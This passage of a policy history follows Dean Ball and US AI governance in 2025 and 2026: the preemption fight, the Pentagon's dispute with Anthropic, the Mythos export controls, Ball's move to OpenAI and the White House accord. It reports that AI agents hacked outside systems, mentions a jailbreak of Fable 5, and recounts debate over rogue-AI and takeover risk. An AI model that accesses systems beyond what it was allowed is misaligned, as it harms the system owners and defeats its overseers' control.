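*What if superintelligence is just weak*, a reply on LessWrong, argues that an AI need only be better than humans, not omnipotent, to destroy humanity. It asks readers to imagine a tiger cub and then the same animal a year later, and likewise to picture AI running laboratories, armies and infrastructure, a world close to one that Ball himself describes, in which AI is so embedded that life without it is hard to imagine. The reply also compares Ball with the economist Robin Hanson, who argued in 2008 that innovation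 is too widely spread for one AI to race ahead of all its rivals. According to the reply, Hanson's argument is about how fast and how evenly AI power would grow, and doesn't show that humanity would survive.

The reply is right that omnipotence is the wrong standard. One commenter noted that Ball's argument would also prove that humans could never cause human extinction. But the reply's argument depends on people first handing over a great deal of control, and Ball had told Wiblin why he doubted they would. No elected leader would want to give up control of the military, he said, and just linking its existing equipment might take 15 or 20 years. By his own estimates, though, superintelligence would probably arrive before that work was finished. His case therefore depends on governments staying cautious long after caution begins to have serious drawbacks.

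Another commenter defended Ball against the reply's tone and pointed out that his view had changed. Ball now called extinction "highly unlikely" and had said alignment might again become a more central issue for him. A third thought the real dispute was over whether change would be gradual or sudden. In this commenter's view, people who expect a gradual process tolerate continued development because they believe society can correct its mistakes along the way, while people who expect a sudden jump do not.

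This disagreement matters less for immediate policy than its heat suggests. Wiblin, who put the risk of a rogue AI at roughly 10%, said he would want interpretability research, transparency, and AI systems that monitor other AI systems. Ball agreed that all of these would help in many possible futures. He thought the danger of terrorists using AI to make a pathogen was obvious and already justified many of the same steps.

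### The fight over state laws

The dispute about preemption tested whether the two sides could turn that agreement into a bargain. It began in May 2025, when the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium as part of Trump's budget bill. R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* explains that the moratorium would have stopped states and cities from enforcing any law aimed specifically at AI models, AI systems or automated decisions. The moratorium set no federal safety rules in return. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) warned that it would block state rules on frontier AI, such as New York's proposed RAISE Act, and laws on consumer protection and children's safety.

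Republicans did much to defeat the moratorium. Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* describes an alliance against it that ran from Bernie Sanders to Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist. Seventeen Republican governors signed a letter opposing it. Senator Josh Hawley was among the first lawmakers who wanted to kill it outright, according to Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation. Senators Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn tried to save it by cutting the term to five years, but Bannon and others protested to Blackburn's office, the compromise collapsed, and the Senate voted almost unanimously to remove the moratorium. The Center for American Progress (2025) attributes the defeat partly to poor drafting and procedural problems.

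Ball was right that safety advocates could find conservative allies. But these allies cared mainly about children and the powers of states, and some thought building a mind greater than the human one was blasphemous. They joined safety advocates to stop a measure, which is much easier than agreeing on a new one, and many were opposing the technology wing of Trump's own coalition.

That autumn, Ball offered a trade in *Be It Enacted*. Companies spending heavily on AI research would have to publish how they test for and reduce catastrophic risks. Developers of widely used language models would have to publish a "model spec", a document setting out how a model should behave, including towards children. In exchange, for three years states could pass no new laws aimed at AI developers on algorithmic pricing, algorithmic discrimination, mental health or disclosure. Ordinary state law, including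 the right to sue for harm, would still apply to AI. The companies' duties would continue after the limit on states expired. Ball drafted the proposal as a bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*.

Ball's terms appeared generous. He told 80,000 Hours that he wanted preemption mostly to stop professions from shielding themselves against AI, and much less to stop frontier safety bills. But his proposed ban on new disclosure laws would have kept any other state from passing its own version of SB 53. He also accepted Bullock's point that preemption works best where people already agree on the right rules, and admitted that they did not agree on the rules for AI.

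Anton Leicht, who writes about the politics of AI, backed the idea a week later. In *A Preemption Deal Worth Making*, he argued that safety advocates were misjudging their own strength. Public anxiety about AI was growing, but it was about jobs and children. Unions and child-safety groups had helped defeat a moratorium that threatened laws each of them cared about, but they had no reason to fight for a clause on frontier testing and would give it up to win the last vote a bill needed. Meanwhile the industry was putting $200 million into political action committees, which could scare members of Congress away from safety groups in particular, since few voters cared about frontier safety. Leicht thought both camps should settle while they still had influence.

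But Leicht thought Ball was offering too little. Ball's safety terms would mostly have written SB 53 into federal law, and since SB 53 did not seem to be in much danger, advocates would not break with their allies to save it. Leicht suggested adding light testing of models before release, or some minimal regulation of the companies that build them.

He also described why advocates were holding back. If they negotiated and the deal collapsed, they would have damaged the coalition that beat the moratorium and gained nothing. Some expected a friendlier Congress after the 2026 elections, and some hoped to match the industry's money with their own. Others saw their opponents weakening and wondered why they should give them a win. Peyton Hornberger of the Alliance for Secure AI told Woolf that the new committees' backers did not seem open to compromise and that they took the view that "any guardrails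 will slow us down".

Leicht's account of coalition politics is persuasive, but his bargain needed someone in power who was willing to accept safety rules in exchange for preemption. In November Trump declared that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard", according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), and the Institute for Law and AI described a late attempt to add preemption to a must-pass bill. That attempt also failed. On 11 December, the day after Wiblin released the interview, Trump signed an executive order calling for a "minimally burdensome national standard" in place of 50 state ones and directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

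An executive order cannot cancel state laws by itself, and only Congress could create the permanent disclosure duties in Ball's bill. The White House had moved against the states without offering the safety half of the trade. For advocates who already doubted its good faith, this was a stronger reason for caution than anything in the Action Plan's opening pages. Steinhauser, who had been "pretty happy" with the plan, was still resisting in June 2026. That month, two members of Congress from opposite parties proposed a federal law that did cover catastrophic risk. ArcaMax reports that he praised that part but said a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts".

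## Ball's break with the administration and its turn toward oversight, 2026

Ball left the White House in August 2025 without a policy disagreement. He publicly broke with the administration on 2 March 2026, when he condemned its treatment of Anthropic in "Clawed", an essay in Hyperdimensional. Sacks had accused Anthropic of fear-mongering the previous autumn.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Ball told the political scientist Yascha Mounk that the dispute began with a June 2024 contract in which Anthropic agreed to let the military use Claude, its AI model, for classified work, including combat operations (Mounk, *Dean Ball on Who Should Control AI*). Among other limits, the contract restricted mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that find, track and kill people with no human involved. The Trump administration expanded the contract in July 2025 and kept those restrictions. Ball was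 at OSTP then but had no part in the deal. That autumn Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, decided that the terms were too onerous and set out to renegotiate them.

By January the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic*. Anthropic asked for guarantees on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon refused. The Pentagon could have cancelled the contract, but instead it threatened to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. That label stops military contractors from using a supplier's products, and officials normally keep it for companies under foreign control, such as Huawei. The formal notice came on 4 March. Rosen (2026), in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*, calls the designation an unprecedented move against an American company.

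Ball wrote "Clawed" two days before the notice, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was promising a broader ban, covering any commercial relations between military contractors and Anthropic. Ball thought Hegseth almost surely lacked that power. Read literally, the ban would have cut Anthropic off from chips and cloud computing and forced Nvidia, Google and Amazon to sell their stakes in it. Ball wrote that Hegseth intended to commit "corporate murder".

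His argument did not depend on Anthropic being right about surveillance or weapons. He asked readers to imagine the military demanding everyone's search data from Google and threatening the company with the same label if it objected. He saw no difference in principle. He argued that private property means nothing if a company can neither set its terms nor walk away, and that conservatives should care about that more than most. He noted that the government had not put the label on Chinese AI providers such as DeepSeek. He also saw the episode as part of a longer decline, in which Congress seldom legislates and presidents stretch old powers to cover new aims. He called it a "death rattle of the old republic" but did not blame the decline on one president or party. Gizmodo's *‘Corporate Murder’* reports that most of Trump's committed supporters applauded the Pentagon. Ball later told The Cognitive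 Revolution that he would have resigned if he had still been in government.

With Mounk, he explained why a company might want limits stricter than the law. Agencies may buy commercial data about Americans and analyse it, and the law doesn't count the analysis as surveillance. Until now, most people were protected because nobody would pay an analyst to follow an ordinary family around. Millions of AI agents would bring the cost of that work close to zero without any change in the law, so "all lawful purposes" covers far more than it did when legislators wrote the rules.

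The government had a case too. Mounk argued to Ball that few people want private individuals controlling technology on which national security depends. A military that relies on a model has reason to worry about a supplier that can alter it or object to its use during a crisis. Officials said that Amodei, when asked about missile defence, replied that the Pentagon would have to call him. According to a reader's summary in the comments on Hyperdimensional, Ball told Ezra Klein that people who had been in the room denied this.

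In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, but on 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and in mid-November the ruling still stood. The ruling largely answers Ball's doubts about whether the Pentagon could use the label, though not about Hegseth's wider ban. It doesn't address his complaint that the Pentagon had picked a needless fight, which he thought it could have settled "in a thousand different ways" even if its worries were sound.

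The order of events is a problem for the case for cooperation. Anthropic had done roughly what Ball urged safety advocates to do in 2024 by making a narrow agreement with the Trump administration on specific terms. A different official then reread the agreement, and the government punished the company for holding to it. Sacks's accusations had shown only that cooperation might not earn goodwill. This dispute showed that a signed agreement might not last, which is a much better reason to want any future agreement written into law.

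Still, one department does not represent the whole government. Ball said in June that other agencies were using Claude without trouble. The National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the Pentagon, had reportedly kept its own contract and respected both of Anthropic's limits. An advocate could still make a deal with particular officials, but it would depend on those officials keeping their jobs.

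Mowshowitz sided with Ball. In *Anthropic Officially, Arbitrarily and Capriciously Designated a Supply Chain Risk*, he called the designation an escalation "purely as punishment". The final designation was narrower than the one Hegseth had threatened, and Ball and Mowshowitz both urged people not to say the Pentagon had backed down, because it might then do something worse.

### Mythos and the June order

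On 4 May, Ball and Ben Buchanan, who had advised President Biden on AI, published *A.I. Is a National Security Risk. We Aren't Doing Nearly Enough* in The New York Times. "We come from different parties," they wrote, but they agreed that AI already posed immediate dangers and that Washington lacked urgency. They asked for tighter export controls on advanced chips and mandatory safety audits for frontier developers, according to AI Law Wiki (2026). In 2024 Ball had wanted companies to publish safety policies and keep to them, with no regulator approving the documents. Mandatory audits would let outsiders check whether companies followed their policies.

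By then another Anthropic product, the Mythos model, had alarmed the White House too. Mythos was extraordinarily good at finding weaknesses in software. Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026) report in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that it identified more than 10,000 critical flaws in open-source programs in a single month. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took charge of the response. In May the White House suggested a review of new models similar to drug approval, then retreated when the industry objected.

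On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". It asked frontier developers to voluntarily submit models to the government up to 30 days before releasing them even to "trusted partners". The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency were to design a classified process for deciding which models the order covers and measuring their capabilities. The order also set up a clearinghouse where agencies, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure could share information about software flaws, and it told agencies to strengthen their own defences. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, thought few people would object to the cybersecurity measures in isolation, and Ball liked the part about fixing software flaws.

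Amodei wanted to go further than the order, proposing compulsory third-party testing, with governments able to block dangerous releases. Amazon's chief executive reportedly told Bessent about a jailbreak, a way round a model's safeguards, in Anthropic's Fable 5. Officials asked Amodei to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. He refused, arguing that the flaw was narrow, and about two weeks after the order the administration imposed export controls on both models. Anthropic could not identify foreign users in real time, so it shut off public access everywhere. The Commerce Department let about 100 vetted American organisations use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls entirely on 30 June. Meanwhile, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of approved customers at the White House's request.

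Ball told The Cognitive Revolution that the administration had strayed from the Action Plan, first by taking the risks too lightly and then by "overcorrecting" with measures that did not address them. The export controls particularly bothered him. The plan had promised to spread American AI around the world, and Ball, as a private citizen, had spent months assuring foreigners that the United States would not switch off their models in a fit of anger. The United States then did so with about 90 minutes' notice.

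Ball objected to classified testing partly because he believed Americans have a right to know what is happening at the frontier, and partly because he thought secrecy led to worse decisions. He described society as a system for processing information, in which millions of people work out in parallel how to live with each new capability. The administration had handed that work to perhaps 20 officials, most of whom, in his estimate, knew little about AI. He thought the government might eventually test models the public had never heard of against standards nobody could disclose, and decide alone who could use them. Such a monopoly, he believed, could lead to "very scary outcomes" for civil liberties under any president.

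Some secrecy is hard to avoid, since a public test of hacking ability can also teach people to hack, and Ball acknowledged that the NSA's experts were excellent. But June went much as he had feared. In "What Should Be Done", an essay published late that month, he wrote that a supposedly voluntary programme had become "a de facto involuntary licensing pre-approval regime". The administration used export law, not the June order, against Anthropic, but the companies' position was much the same, because they needed permission and did not know how to get it. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) called the ban on foreign users chaotic. It argued that gutted agencies, contradictory impulses on regulation and susceptibility to outside interests undermined trust in the administration's ability to oversee AI. Carson, who had cautiously welcomed the Action Plan,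 warned that improvised orders could lose America its lead and still let dangerous systems through.

According to SmarterX's *The Government Says Its AI Testing Is Voluntary*, Ball's alternative was to regulate companies rather than individual models, because any threshold for models soon goes out of date. Federal law would require each company to publish a safety framework. Private auditors would check whether the company followed it, and would also examine how the company controlled the use of AI to build better AI. The government would certify the auditors, as it licenses accountants. Paul Roetzer, SmarterX's founder, thought auditors would be hard to find, since the few people able to audit a frontier company can earn enormous sums working for one.

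Ball thought the bill closest to this was the draft by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, which Steinhauser had partly praised. It would require published safety frameworks and twice-yearly independent audits, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. In return, it would block state laws on AI model development for three years. This resembles the trade Ball had offered the previous autumn, with stronger safety terms but also a larger concession, because it would override California's SB 53. Safety advocates were among its critics. Without waiting for Congress, Illinois became the first state to pass a requirement for annual outside audits of frontier models, according to the law firm Mintz (2026).

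Ball also predicted that the government's approach would "break the AI industry within three to six months". He reasoned that companies earn back the cost of a model in its first months on the market, and that nobody builds a $100 billion data centre to serve 100 approved customers. The administration lifted its controls on Anthropic's models within days, too soon to test his prediction properly. By late September OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

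### Joining OpenAI

Ball had not yet joined OpenAI when he wrote that essay, but he had announced on 18 June that he would lead a new team there called Strategic Futures. He started on 6 July. The team works on public policy proposals and the company's internal governance, separately from OpenAI's lobbyists. "The frontier lab is a new kind of institution under the sun," Ball said in Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI*. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, said they would not always agree and called this "a good thing".

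Ball gave The Cognitive Revolution a more specific reason. He expected the most important decisions about advanced AI to increasingly concern what companies did with new models internally, especially in their own research. Companies would make those decisions before any release, so rules that applied only at release would come too late. He had concluded that he could not properly understand these companies from outside.

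Ball had been useful as a go-between partly because he didn't seem to be defending any company's interests. Within weeks, people who disagreed with him were treating him as a representative of OpenAI. In July he suggested that the administration would end up discouraging the use of Chinese AI models by making it legally risky. Sacks, by then an outside adviser, asked whether Ball was advocating regulatory capture, which he had accused Anthropic of. Ball replied that he was describing a likely policy and did not think it a good one. Michael, the official who had reopened Anthropic's contract, called him the industry's "supreme village idiot" and said there was a 40-point gap between Ball's real and imagined IQ. Axios' *Top Pentagon official blasts OpenAI's Dean Ball* noted that the quarrel might bring OpenAI closer scrutiny.

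On 5 August, the Revolving Door Project, a progressive group that tracks corporate influence on government, criticized Ball in *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026). It listed his ties to the Heritage Foundation and other conservative think tanks. It added that OpenAI had spent $2.22 million on federal lobbying in the first half of the year, and that preemption, which Ball has long supported, was one of the company's main goals. It also mentioned his opposition to SB 1047, but left out his support for SB 53 and his criticism of the Pentagon.

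Ball held most of these views before OpenAI hired him, so the job does not explain them, but it does give listeners a reason to discount them. When he argues for federal rules over state ones, or against making companies wait for permission, he is now asking for policies that would benefit his employer. He has said that readers treat everything he posts as OpenAI's view. Republicans who distrust the AI companies and safety advocates who distrust OpenAI both have less reason to accept him as an impartial mediator.

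In exchange, he got a chance to influence a company whose internal decisions badly needed attention. According to Basu, The New York Times revealed on 29 September that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

### The September accord and the auditors

The same day, Trump and the heads of the largest AI companies presented the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new official term for all AI. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it. The one-page accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. The companies promised to let auditors assess whether their systems work as intended. They also promised to keep their tools from hacking into systems "in unintended ways" (The Straits Times, *Trump,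 AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026), something OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents had already done.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Vance, who in Paris had dismissed hand-wringing about safety, now presented the accord as a way of working with the companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility". Amodei signed but told reporters it was only "a start". Four days earlier, the appeals court had upheld his company's designation as a security risk.

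The White House has since set a December deadline for the companies to hire outside auditors. Like Ball's plan, the arrangement uses private auditors, but it lacks the plan's legal basis. Basu notes that the accord refers only vaguely to future "laws or regulations". A company that breaks its commitments faces embarrassment but no penalty under the accord.

Ball had hoped in 2024 that Republicans would study the major risks of AI and act on them where necessary. They have now begun to, but the timing suggests that AI capabilities were the main cause. As late as December 2025, the administration's main initiative on AI rules was its order against state laws. It turned to testing after Mythos, and to auditors after AI agents had broken into real companies. Bessent and Amazon's chief executive, neither of them from the AI safety community, played leading parts in June. Voters also mattered.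 A Reuters/Ipsos poll in September found 73% worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and the midterm elections were five weeks away when Trump presented the accord.

This fits poorly with Ball's theory of a party that acts on ideas without waiting for pressure. He had also imagined Republicans hiring good scientists and leaving them alone, yet he wrote in June that the government had dismissed a new head of its AI standards centre within days. His theory fits the form of the response better. An administration suspicious of regulation chose voluntary tests and a promise of good behaviour, and it drew on ideas already in the Action Plan, such as outside evaluations. Ball's work had given officials ideas to use, though they used them only after they were frightened.

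In a lecture at Harvard in October, Ball said he thought AI incidents would become worse and faster, and that much of frontier AI governance would be "built in a state of crisis", according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). He also attacked what he called the industry's "silent consensus" that machines will inevitably take over running companies and governments. He thought its adherents had overestimated the speed of the change, since AI had put far fewer people out of work than they would once have predicted. But he conceded that if companies run entirely by AI began to beat human competitors, "many foundational tenets of liberalism" might have to go.
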